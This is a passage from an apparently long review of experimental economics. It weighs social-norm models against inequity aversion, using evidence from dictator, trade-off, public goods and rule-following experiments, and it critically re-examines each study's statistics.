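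| | Other player hands over | Other player keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over | 20 | −15 |
| Keep | 15 | 10 |

This player wants to hand the money over if the other player does, and to keep it if the other player keeps. With these numbers, handing it over is better when the chance that the other player will too is above five in six, or about 83 percent. A friendly name that raises the player's estimate from 75 to 90 percent would therefore change the choice without changing α or β.

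Ellingsen and others tested this explanation in 2012. According to Goerg and colleagues, the description affected cooperation when both players chose at the same time, but not when they chose in turn and the second player knew the first's choice. In Goerg and colleagues' own experiment, players expected more cooperation when cooperating meant giving, and those who expected more also cooperated more. But they stated their expectations after choosing, so some may have assumed that others would act as they had.

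The norm model can explain the same results, since a friendly name might make keeping the money less appropriate. Strategic games therefore provide little evidence for one model over the other. A dictator doesn't have to predict anyone else's choice, so expectations about other players are a much less plausible explanation for a wording effect in a dictator game, or any other game with one decision-maker.

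### Labels that say which choice is right

Capraro and Rand (2018), in *Do the Right Thing*, found large effects in a game of this kind. In their trade-off game, one person chooses between two ways of paying three people. The equal option pays everyone 13 cents. The efficient option pays the chooser 15 cents, the second person 23 and the third 13, which is more money in total but unequally divided.

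Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion predicts the same choice whatever the labels are. With three players, it averages the penalties over the two other people. For someone with α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, the efficient option is worth 15 − 0.5 × 8/2 − 0.3 × 2/2 = 12.7 and the equal option is worth 13, so this person should always choose the equal option.

One experiment labeled the equal option "more fair" and the efficient one "less fair" for some participants. For the others, it labeled the efficient option "more generous" and the equal one "less generous". An earlier experiment told participants that they could choose "to be nice", which meant restoring equality in one version and giving the second person money in the other. The earlier experiment also varied how much everyone started with, so the first is the better test of wording. Participants in both experiments also played an ordinary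 dictator game with 10 cents.

| Choice with the favourable label | Share choosing the equal option | Dictator gift from those who chose equality | Dictator gift from those who chose efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal option "more fair" | 55% | 37% | 19% |
| Efficient option "more generous" | 23% | 14% | 30% |
| "Nice" to restore equality | 49% | 40% | 19% |
| "Nice" to give | 9% | 17% | 30% |

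The fairness and generosity labels changed the share of people choosing equality by 32 percentage points. With 263 participants, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 21 to 44 points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The last two columns are the main evidence for Capraro and Rand's broader claim that people who share have a general preference for doing what they think is morally right. People who had chosen whichever option had the favourable label gave more in the dictator game. If generous dictators disliked inequality, those who chose the equal option should have given more under either label, and if generous dictators wanted to increase the total, those who chose the efficient option should have given more. The evidence is weaker for the version in which being nice meant giving, because only about 18 people there chose equality.

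Another 369 people judged which option was morally right in the two "nice" versions. When being nice meant restoring equality, 77 percent called the equal option right, and when it meant giving, 86 percent called the efficient option right. The wording shifted moral judgements in the same direction as choices, but by more. The efficient option also paid the chooser 2 cents more, which may be why only about half chose equality even when most people thought it right.

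The labels might instead have worked through a descriptive norm, by suggesting what other people usually choose. To test this, Capraro and Rand told 496 new participants how five earlier players had chosen. When being nice meant restoring equality, 66 percent chose the equal option after learning that four of the five had done so, compared with 54 percent after learning that only one had. Changing the version made a much larger difference, of 54 and 37 points under the two kinds of information. But five strangers' choices are weak evidence of what people usually do, so descriptive norms could still have a larger effect than this experiment found.

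### Following the label or pleasing the experimenter?

Capraro and Rand acknowledge that they deliberately created a demand effect. They see no problem with this, because they wanted to learn how people respond to cues about what is appropriate. They also argue that changing people's moral judgements is better evidence of cause and effect than Krupka and Weber's method of comparing ratings with choices.

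But their method doesn't separate following a norm from following the experimenter's hints. Someone who readily takes hints might choose the option called "nice" and also give money in the dictator game, because being asked to divide money suggests that one should share it. The link between the two games would then reflect compliance with the experimenter rather than a general moral preference. Choosing the equal option also cost only 2 cents, so even a weak wish to comply could have been enough to produce that choice.

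Another of their experiments makes this explanation somewhat less likely. The 275 participants played a dictator game in which both players started with 5 cents and the dictator could only take. When being nice in the trade-off game meant restoring equality, participants who did so left the recipient 40 percent of the money in the dictator game, while those who did not left 14 percent. If the nice participants had simply been following hints, the invitation to take should have made them take more. However, the equal starting division could also have been a hint to leave the money alone.

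*Playing with words*, by Capraro, Vanzo and Cabrales, lists five later studies that replicated the main effect on choices. Capraro co-wrote three of them.

### Stealing, donating and boosting

*The power of moral words* (Capraro and Vanzo, 2019) tested whether wording changes choices in an "extreme" dictator game, where the dictator decides which of two people gets 50 cents and which gets nothing. Each of the 567 participants saw one of six verbs. Some chose whether to steal all the money from the other person. Others chose whether to take, demand, give or donate it, or to "boost" the other person with it.

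Dictators were most likely to let the recipient have the money when the alternative was to steal it, and least likely when the generous option was to boost the recipient. Sharing did not differ significantly between "give" and "take". In the norm model, "steal" would work by making it seem less appropriate to keep the money. Not boosting someone sounds harmless, so "boost" gives a selfish dictator little reason to share.

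In a second study, 221 new participants rated the verbs from "extremely wrong" to "extremely right". Capraro and Vanzo report that these ratings can explain the differences in generosity. Because the raters had not played, they had no choices of their own to justify. But the comparison covers only six verbs, and verbs that differ in moral tone also differ in other ways.

Some people seem to expect moral words to influence others. Capraro, Vanzo and Cabrales let recipients choose which of the six descriptions a dictator would read. The 332 recipients who passed the comprehension checks chose "steal" significantly more often than the one time in six expected by chance. In follow-up studies, recipients chose "steal" more often than dictators did, and recipients who chose it were more likely to expect the money than those who chose "boost".

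### Words about ownership

Besides expressing disapproval, the word "steal" normally implies that the money belongs to the other person, so it could change the dictator's view of who is entitled to it. A dictator who wants people to keep what is theirs might then respond to the word because of a distributional preference.

Much milder wording can have a similar effect. In *Mine or ours?*, Bergh and Wichardt (2022) ran a classroom dictator game with three sets of standard instructions. Students gave an average of 35 percent when the instructions presented the task as one of generosity, and 52 percent when they presented it as one of distribution. Bergh and Wichardt found that the instructions changed students' views of who owned the money, and that these views influenced giving. Describing the task as generosity seems to have led dictators to see the money as theirs. If they had simply taken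 the mention of generosity as a hint to be generous, we would expect them to have given more under that wording.

Keser and Späth (2021), in *Charitable Giving*, varied ownership more directly. They called either the decision-maker or the recipient charity the "owner" of the money, and participants donated significantly more when the charity was the owner. A norm against taking other people's property would explain this, but so would a preference for outcomes that respect ownership. To separate the two, researchers would need to measure beliefs about ownership as well as appropriateness, and test whether the appropriateness ratings still predict choices among people who agree about whose money it is.

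### The same words, different norms

In *Rhetoric matters*, Chang, Krupka and Chen measured both norms and choices in a series of dictator games, described either in neutral language or in the politically charged language of taxation. The tax language made Democrats favour more equal outcomes and made Republicans reluctant to redistribute money, even when not redistributing put them at a disadvantage. In those cases, both selfishness and inequity aversion would have led Republicans to redistribute.

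Norms changed along with choices, as the norm model predicts. The difference between the parties also makes demand characteristics a less plausible explanation, because Democrats and Republicans would have had to find different hints in the same instructions. The tax language may have reminded participants of their political identity and so of their own party's norms. If so, averaging N across all participants could hide most of the effect.

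### When do words matter?

Words may matter most when people are otherwise unsure what is right. In Capraro and Rand's study, 89 percent of raters said that giving half was the right thing to do in an ordinary dictator game. A new name for the game is unlikely to change such a widely shared view. In the trade-off game, equality conflicts with a larger total, and in the extreme dictator game an even split is impossible, so a label can more easily influence what people think is right. This would explain both the null results and the large effects, but nobody has tested it by varying both uncertainty and wording in the same experiment.

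If wording affects sharing by changing what people consider appropriate, larger changes in appropriateness ratings should produce larger changes in sharing. That did not always happen in *The Importance of Peers for Compliance with Norms of Fair Sharing*, the experiment mentioned earlier, where switching from giving to taking changed the norm but not how much people shared. Simon Gächter, Leonie Gerhards and Daniele Nosenzo ran it with 850 participants, 134 of whom only rated the actions. They also varied where the recipient's earlier money came from.

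In the main giving game, two dictators with £12 each could give up to £4 to the same recipient, who started with nothing. The second dictator saw what the first had given. The comparison game had only one dictator, and chance determined whether the recipient already had £0, £1, £2, £3 or £4.

| Source of the recipient's earlier money | Rating of giving £2 when the recipient has £0 | Rating of giving £2 when the recipient has £4 | Change in average gift per extra £1 |
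|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | −0.04 | 0.28 | −31p |
| Another dictator | 0.14 | −0.36 | −1p |

When chance had given the recipient more money, raters became more lenient and dictators gave less, as the norm model predicts. When another dictator had been generous, raters judged a gift of £2 more harshly, so the model predicts that dictators would give more, but on average they did not. The 95 percent confidence interval for the average change in giving runs from a drop of about 11 pence to a rise of about 10 pence, so the experiment probably did not miss a large effect.

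Inequity aversion did no better. With one dictator, the Fehr-Schmidt model predicts a gift of either nothing or £4, however much the recipient already has, because the dictator never has less than the recipient. With two dictators, it predicts that anyone who gives will tend to match the other dictator, to avoid ending up with less. Neither pattern appeared in the averages.

Gächter and colleagues suggest that people disagreed about the norm or differed in how much they cared about it. When the first dictator had given £1, most raters considered it appropriate for the second to give £1 too, but 41 percent considered it inappropriate. Some apparently thought the second dictator should follow the first, while others thought only about how little the recipient had. The researchers also estimated that about 90 percent of dictators put a positive weight on appropriateness in the one-dictator giving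 game, but only 51 to 57 percent did in the games with two dictators or with taking.

The second estimate is a problem for the norm model if γ is meant to be a stable trait, because the researchers assigned people to the games at random. Disagreement about the norm could explain part of the gap, but raters agreed about as much in the taking game with one dictator as in the giving game, and the average ratings still didn't predict choices in that taking game.

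## Do people who obey arbitrary rules also share more?

If norm sensitivity (γ) is a stable trait, people who give up money to follow one norm should also do so for others, including norms unrelated to sharing. The experiments so far changed the game and looked for a change in behaviour. Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov instead compared people playing the same game. They measured how much money people would lose to obey a pointless rule, then observed how the same people treated others. Obedient people tend to give more in dictator games, but the relationship is modest and varies a lot between samples.

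The test works only if the rule is pointless. If obeying it costs the person money and affects nobody else, distributional models predict that everyone will break it, just as selfish people would. A link between obedience and sharing would have to come from something those models leave out. The norm model includes such a factor, γ, which affects both.

### The traffic-light task

In *Norms Make Preferences Social*, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015) gave participants €8 and control of a stick figure that walked across a screen past five red traffic lights. Every second cost 8 cents. Each light turned green five seconds after the figure reached it, but participants could press a button to walk on at once. The instructions said the rule was to wait for green but gave no reason and mentioned no penalty. Waiting at all five lights reduced a participant's earnings from about €6 to about €4.

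Among participants who read that sentence, 62.5 percent waited at every light. Another 48 participants read instructions that explained when the lights would change but didn't mention a rule, and only 12.5 percent of them waited the full time. Most of the obedience therefore came from stating the rule, not from a habit of stopping at red lights.

Some participants then played a dictator or ultimatum game with €16. The table shows the rank correlation (ρ) between waiting time and each decision.

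| Decision | Participants | ρ | Reported p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift in the dictator game | 67 | 0.19 | 0.061 |
| Offer in the ultimatum game | 69 | 0.11 | 0.179 |
| Lowest offer accepted in the ultimatum game | 69 | 0.03 | 0.397 |

These p-values match one-sided tests, which look only for a positive relationship. Two-sided tests would roughly double them, to 0.12 for the dictator game.

Kimbrough and Vostroknutov argue that waiting time is a noisy measure, so differences should be clearer at the extremes. The tenth of dictators who waited longest gave nearly twice as much as the tenth who waited least. Among ultimatum responders, the lowest acceptable offer averaged €5 in the top tenth and €2 in the bottom tenth. But each group had only seven people. Since well over half of all participants obeyed completely, those with the longest waits were probably just slower to click after the light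 changed. Comparing the dictators who obeyed fully with the rest gives p = 0.075.

Later reviews draw stronger conclusions from these results than the correlations support. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) and *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (Capraro and Perc, 2021) both report that obedience predicts which offers people reject. Capraro and Perc conclude that giving, returning trust and punishing unfairness all come from a desire to follow a personal norm. The evidence on punishment from this task is a correlation of 0.03 and the comparison of seven people with seven others.

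The norm model can explain why obedience did not predict ultimatum offers, because people who care little about norms still offer a lot if they fear refusal. Proposers offered 43 percent of the money on average, while dictators gave 25 percent. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov also take the difference between the two games as evidence that the task does not simply measure generosity. That argument is weaker, because fear of refusal would hide differences in generosity as much as differences in norm sensitivity.

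Gifts from people who broke the rule are harder to explain with the norm model. Suppose that waiting at all the lights has an appropriateness rating of 1 and ignoring them has −1. Waiting costs €2, so it is worthwhile if γ is greater than m. Giving half of €16 costs €8 and, on Krupka and Weber's ratings, raises appropriateness from −0.80 to 0.87, so it is worthwhile only if γ is more than about 4.8 times m. Under the model, then, everyone who gives half should also wait at the lights, and people who ignore the lights should give nothing. Yet the 10% of people who waited least still gave more than half as much as the 10% who waited longest. Some of them may have cared about the recipient's money, or cared more about fairness than about the experimenter's rule. In the second case, a person's γ is not the same for every norm.

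### Sorting people into groups

Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2012), in *Rules, Rule-Following, and Cooperation*, tested whether obedient people cooperate better with each other. From each set of eight participants, they put the four who had waited longest in one group and the other four in another, without telling them. Each group then played ten rounds of a public goods game. Each round, every member received 50 tokens and could contribute any number of them to a common fund, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally among the four. The group earns most when everyone contributes everything, even though each member can earn more by contributing nothing.

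Both kinds of group began by contributing just under 60 percent. By the tenth round, the obedient groups were contributing 64 percent and the others 29 percent. With only nine groups of each kind, the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but the difference in trend was statistically significant (p = 0.003 in the published version).

In 28 groups that the experimenters did not sort, waiting time did not predict how much a person contributed. The task predicts public-goods giving only in sorted groups, though *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* lists such giving among the things it predicts. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov explain the difference by a norm of contributing as long as others do, so obedient people can keep cooperation going among themselves but stop in a mixed group when others stop. Consistent with this, raters judged low contributions less harshly when other members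 had contributed little. In the unsorted groups, obedient people also responded more to what others had just contributed, though the evidence was weak (p = 0.078).

If obedient people were simply altruists, they should have contributed more in the unsorted groups too. But inequity aversion can also make people cooperate only when others do, as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma example. If everyone else contributes everything, a person who holds back one token gains half a token but ends up one token ahead of each other member, which lowers their utility by β. Someone with β above ½ will therefore contribute if the others do, so sorting people by β could produce the same result as sorting them by γ. Defenders of inequity aversion would still have to explain why people with a high β also wait at imaginary traffic lights.

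Kimbrough and Vostroknutov also sorted participants for a trust game. The amount first players sent did not differ between the two kinds of group. Second players returned more in the obedient groups, but the evidence was marginal (p = 0.068). Raters considered it most appropriate to return everything, but almost nobody returned more than half, so the ratings predicted these choices poorly.

### Balls and buckets in five countries

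*A Portable Method of Eliciting Respect for Social Norms* (Kimbrough and Vostroknutov, 2018) replaces traffic lights with a more abstract task, because customs about the lights may differ between countries. Participants dragged balls into a yellow bucket that paid 10 cents per ball or a blue one that paid 5 cents. The instructions said that the rule was to use the blue bucket. The researchers tested 1,090 people in Canada, Italy, the Netherlands, Turkey and the United States. In every country, some people put all the balls in the blue bucket and others put none there.

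Some participants also made a decision that affected others. The table shows how that decision correlated with the share of balls they put in the blue bucket.

| Country | Other decision | Participants | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Dictator game | 44 | 0.42 |
| United States | Dictator game | 70 | 0.51 |
| Canada | Dictator game | 66 | 0.06 |
| Italy | Choices between two divisions of money | 118 | 0.41 |
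| Turkey | Paying a voluntary tax | 128 | 0.22 |

For the three dictator games combined, the correlation is 0.31. Squaring it gives about 0.10, so obedience accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in how dictators ranked by generosity.

The Canadian correlation was indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.62), although the Canadians and Americans played the same version of the dictator game. The difference between the two countries' correlations is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the countries do not differ clearly in a regression that measures how far each gift fell from an equal split, so it is unclear whether Canada is a real exception.

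The dictator game came after the rule-following task and used the same format, with balls that participants assigned to their own bucket or another person's. Some people may have handled the balls similarly both times, which could have raised the correlation. The Italian result is less open to this objection because participants there chose between two fixed divisions. The Turkish result is weaker evidence about sharing, since participants had been told that the rule was to pay all their income in tax. It mainly shows that people who obey one stated rule are more likely to obey another.

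Another 88 people in the United States and Canada did the rule-following task and rated the actions in a dictator game. People who broke the rule more often rated giving nothing, and other gifts of less than half, less negatively, but they agreed with the others that an equal split was best. So part of the link between obedience and sharing may come from different beliefs about N rather than different values of γ. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov suggest that people who break rules may be excusing their own selfishness. If so, this result differs from that of the Maastricht experiment described earlier, in which dictators' ratings showed no sign of self-serving bias.

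### Why people obey

Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, ran the largest study of obedience to arbitrary rules, with 14,034 participants. They distinguish four reasons for following a rule: intrinsic respect for it, incentives, expectations about what others do or approve of, and social preferences (concern for how the outcome affects other people).

The main task had a single traffic light. Participants started with 20 money units, worth $1, and lost one unit per second. The light turned green after 12 seconds. People who waited earned about 35 cents, and people who moved on immediately earned about 85. In the basic version, this choice affected nobody else, so neither incentives nor social preferences gave anyone a reason to obey.

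| Version | Participants | Share who obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic light, no comprehension questions | 4,970 | 70% |
| Traffic light, with comprehension questions | 2,762 | 58% |
| Abstract version without a traffic light, with questions | 1,251 | 60% |
| Nottingham laboratory, with questions | 103 | 60% |
| Repeat of the basic version, with questions | 501 | 55% |
| Disobeying also cost the Red Cross $1 | 507 | 61% |
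| Red Cross version plus a 10% chance of losing all earnings | 515 | 62% |
| Red Cross version plus a 90% chance of losing all earnings | 484 | 78% |

Participants answered comprehension questions about how much they would earn by obeying the rule and by disobeying it. On average, they gave up 48 percent of their possible earnings by following it. Gächter and colleagues note that people in dictator games give up only about 28 percent.

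To measure the effect of expectations, the researchers asked other participants whether they would obey the rule if various percentages of people disapproved of breaking it. About 40 percent said they would if at most a fifth disapproved, and 60 percent if more than four-fifths did. When the question was instead about how many others obeyed, the figure rose from 36 to 60 percent. Descriptive norms thus mattered about as much as injunctive norms, the only kind included in Krupka and Weber's model.

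Some participants also watched recordings of earlier players. In that round, 77 percent of people obeyed the rule when they saw nobody else, compared with 55 percent after watching six people break it. Watching only people who obeyed made no significant difference.

Between 22 and 23 percent of participants said they would obey the rule regardless of what others did or thought. Gächter and colleagues treat this as a minimum estimate of intrinsic respect for the rule. But Gross, Emmerling and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulation of Pro-Sociality and Rule-Following with Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, suggest that unconditional rule-followers may repeat a fixed pattern without feeling conflict. If so, the norm model is wrong to assume that they weigh money against appropriateness.

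Adding the loss to the Red Cross raised obedience by about 7 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 13. The small chance of punishment added almost nothing, and the large one added 16 points. These figures do not show how important each motive is in general. Someone who would have waited for the charity's sake may already have been obeying for another reason, so the 7 points understate how many people cared about the charity. A larger donation might also have raised obedience more.

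The charity result is evidence for distributional preferences. According to the supplement to *Why people follow rules*, raters judged disobedience slightly less harshly when it cost the Red Cross money (p = 0.043), and their view of obedience hardly changed. The difference is surprising and could be chance, but the ratings give no sign that the norm became stricter. The measured norm therefore does not explain the rise in obedience, whereas a wish for the charity to have the money would explain it.

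### What else could obedience measure?

The most obvious alternative explanation is that people defer to the experimenter, who stated the rule. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov accept that their task could be seen as measuring sensitivity to demand characteristics, but argue that this sensitivity is itself a form of norm-following. Gächter and colleagues likewise regard obedience to the experimenter as what they are studying. This is reasonable for understanding obedience, but it doesn't help explain sharing. As in Capraro and Rand's study, people who readily follow the experimenter's hints could produce the correlation between obedience and sharing even if they never followed sharing norms outside the laboratory. A better test would compare obedience in the task with how much the same people share when they don't know they are being studied.

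Confusion explains some of the obedience. Asking participants about the payoffs first reduced obedience by about 12 percentage points, but well over half still obeyed. In a 2021 run, only 25 percent of 381 people obeyed. The researchers discount this result because 60 percent of the participants had suspicious internet addresses and 40 percent said they had done a similar task before. The low figure probably reflects a poor sample, since other samples, including Americans on a different platform and a Swedish panel, had rates of 55 to 58 percent.

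Waiting at the traffic lights also requires patience. Each extra point of self-reported patience, on a scale from 0 to 10, went with a rise of 3.3 percentage points in the probability of obeying. Differences in patience could weaken the correlation between waiting and sharing, and may be one reason the ball task predicted dictator gifts better than the traffic lights did.

There is less support for the idea that obedient people simply want to be good. People prone to shame about their own bad behaviour were slightly more likely to obey, but agreeable people were slightly less likely to, after allowing for other traits. Age, sex, personality and the other measured characteristics together explained only about 6 percent of the variation in who obeyed.

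The same analysis found only a weak link between cooperation and obeying the rule. Among 7,732 people, those who said they would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma only if their partner did were just 2.5 percentage points more likely to obey. The prisoner's dilemma involved no real money, which may have made the answers less informative. *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas* used a game in which groups contributed to avoid a shared loss. Obedient people contributed more than others in one treatment, but about the same in a second that presented the levels of risk in a different order.

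Sharing and obedience also seem to change differently with repetition. In *The dynamics of behavior in modified dictator games*, Brosig-Koch, Riechmann and Weimann (2017) had the same people make sharing decisions on several occasions and found that generosity declined until most choices looked purely selfish. They suggest that demand effects wore off, or that people felt their earlier generosity entitled them to be selfish later. Gächter and colleagues cite a study in which people repeated the ball task after a month and obedience barely changed, from 60.8 to 62.2 percent. If one stable γ explained both behaviours and the norms did not change, sharing should have held steady too. But the two studies used different people, and the sharing study had more repetitions, so a proper comparison would need the same participants to repeat both tasks.

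## What do distributional preferences still explain once norms are measured?

Distributional preferences explain some behaviour that measured norms do not. In an experiment where employees saw how hard a co-worker had worked, inequity aversion predicted their effort better than appropriateness ratings did. Other experiments show that most people respond consistently to the price of giving, and that the weight they put on other people's money in one task helps predict their choices in other tasks. But someone who follows a norm of equality often makes the same choices as someone who dislikes inequality, so much of this evidence fits both models.

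### A contest that inequity aversion won

Gächter, Nosenzo and Sefton (2012), in *Peer Effects in Pro-Social Behavior*, put participants into firms with one employer and two employees. The employer paid each employee a wage of 16 or 32 points. Employee 1 then chose an effort level from 1 to 4, and Employee 2 saw that choice before choosing their own. Each unit of effort earned the employer 10 points, and each unit above the first cost the employee 5, so an employee who cared only about money would always choose 1. Neither employee's effort affected the other's earnings.

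When both wages were high, the 55 people in the role of Employee 2 chose an average effort of 1.42 if the co-worker had chosen an effort of 1, and 2.07 if the co-worker had chosen 4.

Inequity aversion predicts this peer effect. If a highly paid co-worker chooses an effort of 4, they end with 17 points. Each extra unit of effort then lowers Employee 2's payoff by 5 points, but narrows Employee 2's lead over the employer by 15 points and over the co-worker by 5. In Fehr and Schmidt's three-player formula, utility changes by −5 + β × 20/2, which is positive if β is above ½. If the co-worker instead chooses an effort of 1, they keep all 32 points, and any extra effort leaves Employee 2 behind the co-worker. With β below 1 and α at least as large as β, that extra effort always lowers Employee 2's utility. The model therefore predicts that someone with β above ½ will match the co-worker's effort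 exactly.

A norm could produce the same effect. Another 51 students rated the possible effort levels in Krupka and Weber's matching task. The table shows their average ratings for the case of two high wages, converted to the scale from −1 to 1.

| Employee 2's effort | Rating if the co-worker chose 1 | Rating if the co-worker chose 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.57 | −0.91 |
| 2 | −0.11 | −0.39 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
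| 4 | 0.36 | 0.97 |

Gächter and colleagues then estimated conditional logit models like Krupka and Weber's. One model combined the employee's own payoff with the sum of the payoff gaps, and another combined the employee's own payoff with the appropriateness ratings. The next table compares the models' predictions with the average effort in the four situations that the students rated, in all of which the co-worker's wage was 32.

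| Employee 2's wage | Co-worker's effort | Actual effort | Predicted from payoff gaps | Predicted from ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 1.16 | 1.31 | 1.32 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.16 | 1.17 | 1.47 |
| 32 | 1 | 1.42 | 1.31 | 1.41 |
| 32 | 4 | 2.07 | 2.03 | 1.62 |

The ratings predict effort poorly, partly because of the low-paid employees. Raters thought a low-paid employee should choose an effort of 2 when a highly paid co-worker had chosen 4, but most chose 1. A model that put enough weight on appropriateness to explain the peer effect at high wages would predict too much effort at low wages.

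When a third model included both terms, the weight on payoff gaps stayed the same and the weight on ratings fell to about zero. The estimate of the ratings weight is not very precise. At the upper end of its 95 percent confidence interval, moving from a very inappropriate action to a very appropriate one would be worth about 5 points, the cost of one unit of effort.

### Changing the payoffs while the norm stays put

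Two further versions of the experiment changed what inequity aversion predicts. In one, Employee 2's high wage was 30 instead of 32, which should weaken the peer effect. In the other, a random draw decided which employee's wage and effort would count. If the draw picked Employee 2, the co-worker's effort did not affect anyone's payoff, so inequity aversion predicts no peer effect.

The table shows how much effort rose as the co-worker's effort went from 1 to 4 when both wages were high. The "most appropriate" effort is the average of the levels each rater scored highest.

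| Version | Rise in most appropriate effort | Rise in actual effort |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Slightly unequal high wages | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Only one employee counts | 0.75 | 0.18 |

When only one employee counted, the peer effect was significantly smaller than in the original version (p = 0.011) and no longer differed significantly from zero. With slightly unequal wages, the reduction in the peer effect fell just short of significance (p = 0.108). The raters thought the co-worker's example mattered about as much in all three versions. Here the payoffs changed while the ratings stayed about the same, the reverse of the bully game, and behaviour followed the payoffs.

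The logit comparison is much closer in the new versions. In the original, the observed choices are about two million times as likely under the payoff-gap model as under the ratings model. With slightly unequal wages they are only about 20 times as likely, and with the random draw about 8 times. Even these ratios overstate the evidence, because each employee contributed four choices that were probably related. The comparison also favours payoff gaps because they are exact, whereas the ratings are averages from about 50 raters and contain sampling error, which tends to shrink the estimated weight on ratings.

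Inequity aversion also failed to explain one result. In the original version, 60 percent of the people in Employee 2's role chose more than the minimum effort in at least one situation, but only 29 percent did when a random draw picked one employee. The model requires a β of at least ½ for that choice in both versions, and the experimenters assigned people to versions at random, so the two shares should have been about the same. The share may have been lower with the draw because people care about inequality in expected payoffs. In that version, the employer received an extra 20 points, so Employee 2 could expect to end up worse off than the employer.

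The result also supports one formula more than it supports distributional preferences in general. According to Gächter and colleagues, most other models of social preferences, including Bolton and Ockenfels's version of inequity aversion, predict either no peer effect in this game or a negative one.

### How giving responds to its price

If people have stable preferences over how money is distributed, they should respond to the price of giving as consistently as shoppers respond to the price of food. Andreoni and Miller (2002) tested this in *Giving According to GARP* with 176 economics students. Each student divided tokens with a stranger eight or eleven times, and the value of a token depended on who received it. In one decision, each of 60 tokens was worth one point to the student and two points to the stranger, so giving the stranger a point cost the student half a point.

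Students gave away about 37 percent of their tokens when a point for the stranger cost a quarter of a point, 23 percent when it cost one point, and 8.5 percent when it cost four.

The title refers to the generalized axiom of revealed preference, a test of consistency. A student who chooses division A when B is also affordable should not then choose B from another budget that could buy A with something left over. The axiom extends this rule to longer chains of choices. If all of a person's choices pass, a single convex utility function over the two payoffs could have produced them.

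Only 18 students broke this axiom or one of two related rules, and only three did so by more than a small margin. The test was demanding, because about 78 percent of people choosing at random would have failed it with eight decisions and 95 percent with eleven.

About 23 percent of the students always kept everything, 14 percent always equalized the two payoffs, and 6 percent always gave the tokens to whoever would get more from them. The rest roughly resembled one of these groups. In a separate task, 34 students could reduce both people's payoffs in proportion, for example when the student stood to get $1 and the stranger $13. Eight did so at least once, mostly when they stood to get less than the stranger. A dislike of getting less than others would lead people to do this, unlike a norm of generosity.

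A student following a norm could also equalize payoffs every time, so consistent choices do not rule out norms. All the decisions used the same neutral wording, so nothing in the experiment would have changed the norm while keeping the payoffs the same.

Andreoni and Miller themselves expect preferences to shift with anonymity and framing. Their estimates fit the average gifts in several other dictator experiments, but they left two prominent experiments out of the comparison. In those two, even the experimenters could not identify the dictators, who gave only 9 percent in one and 15 percent in the other.

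### Types of people, and how well they predict

Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, looked for groups with similar preferences among 174 Swiss students. The students made a series of choices between two divisions of money. The researchers then used a statistical model to sort them by their choices, without defining the groups beforehand, and found that three types fitted best.

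| Type | Share of students | When ahead of the other person | When behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | About 40% | Would pay 86 cents to give them $1 | Would pay 19 cents to give them $1 |
| Moderately altruistic | About 50% | Would pay 15 cents to give them $1 | Would pay 7 cents to give them $1 |
| Averse to being behind | About 10% | Would pay roughly nothing | Would pay 78 cents to cost them $1 |

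No purely selfish type emerged, and the types were stable over time. Adding a student's type to demographics and personality substantially improved predictions of how the same students behaved in ten trust games and in two games where they could reward or punish another player. The types predicted behavior almost as well as preferences estimated separately for every student, with only 12 estimated numbers instead of 640. However, they wrongly implied that students who disliked being behind would never repay trust, when in fact these students did so if it was fairly cheap.

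These preferences are too weak to explain ordinary dictator games by themselves. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, someone who would pay at most 86 cents to give $1 has a β of about 0.46. Giving $1 in a dictator game costs $1, so the average strong altruist should give nothing. Some individuals will be more generous than their type's average, but most dictators give something. Another motive, such as a norm of sharing, could explain the remaining giving.

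The model has terms for payoffs and for reciprocity but none for appropriateness, so a stable sensitivity to norms could look like stable altruism. The mix of types also depends on the sample. Bruhin and colleagues found no group that disliked both being ahead and being behind, but they cite Kerschbamer and Muller's study of 3,500 Germans, in which about two-thirds did.

Recent work on distributional preferences considers more than final payoffs. Fehr and Charness's survey *Social Preferences* (2024) reviews how merit, luck and concern for equal opportunity affect these preferences, along with the evidence on reciprocity, guilt and self-image.

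### Why equality and appropriateness are hard to separate

In both the standard game and the bully game, Krupka and Weber's raters judged the equal split the most socially appropriate, and they rated divisions lower the further the dictator came out ahead. Across the six divisions that give the dictator at least half, the correlation between the rating and the payoff gap is −0.96 in the standard game and −0.91 in the bully game. A model with only a norm term will therefore attribute much of any taste for equality to norm sensitivity, and a model with only an inequality term will do the reverse.

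This affects Krupka and Weber's γ estimate of 1.858. Within the standard game, ratings differ by up to 1.67, the gap between keeping everything and splitting equally. The rating of any of these six divisions changes by at most 0.23 between the two games. A taste for equality could therefore also explain most of the variation behind the estimate.

The change between the games is better evidence, because a fixed taste for equality cannot produce it. In the bully game, equal splits became more common relative to gifts that left the recipient with $1 to $4. A rough calculation from that change alone gives a γ of about 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.8 to 8.4. The norm term therefore seems to measure more than a taste for equality. But this calculation attributes the whole change to norms, and a tendency to stick with the starting division could have caused some of it.

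Measured norms may also contain distributional preferences. Juan-Bartroli (2025), in *On Injunctive Norms*, proposes that people judge an action by asking how they would fare if everyone did the same, without knowing which role they would have. This predicts that an equal split is the most appropriate choice in a dictator game, and that giving away $8 of $10 is exactly as appropriate as giving $2. Raters, however, consider the larger gift much more appropriate.

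To explain the difference, he adds concern for the other person's payoff to the judgement of appropriateness. In one version of the dictator game, the simple theory fitted the ratings of 35 out of 103 participants, and the theory with this concern added fitted those of another 37. If he is right, a statistical model that controls for appropriateness removes part of the distributional motive it is supposed to measure.

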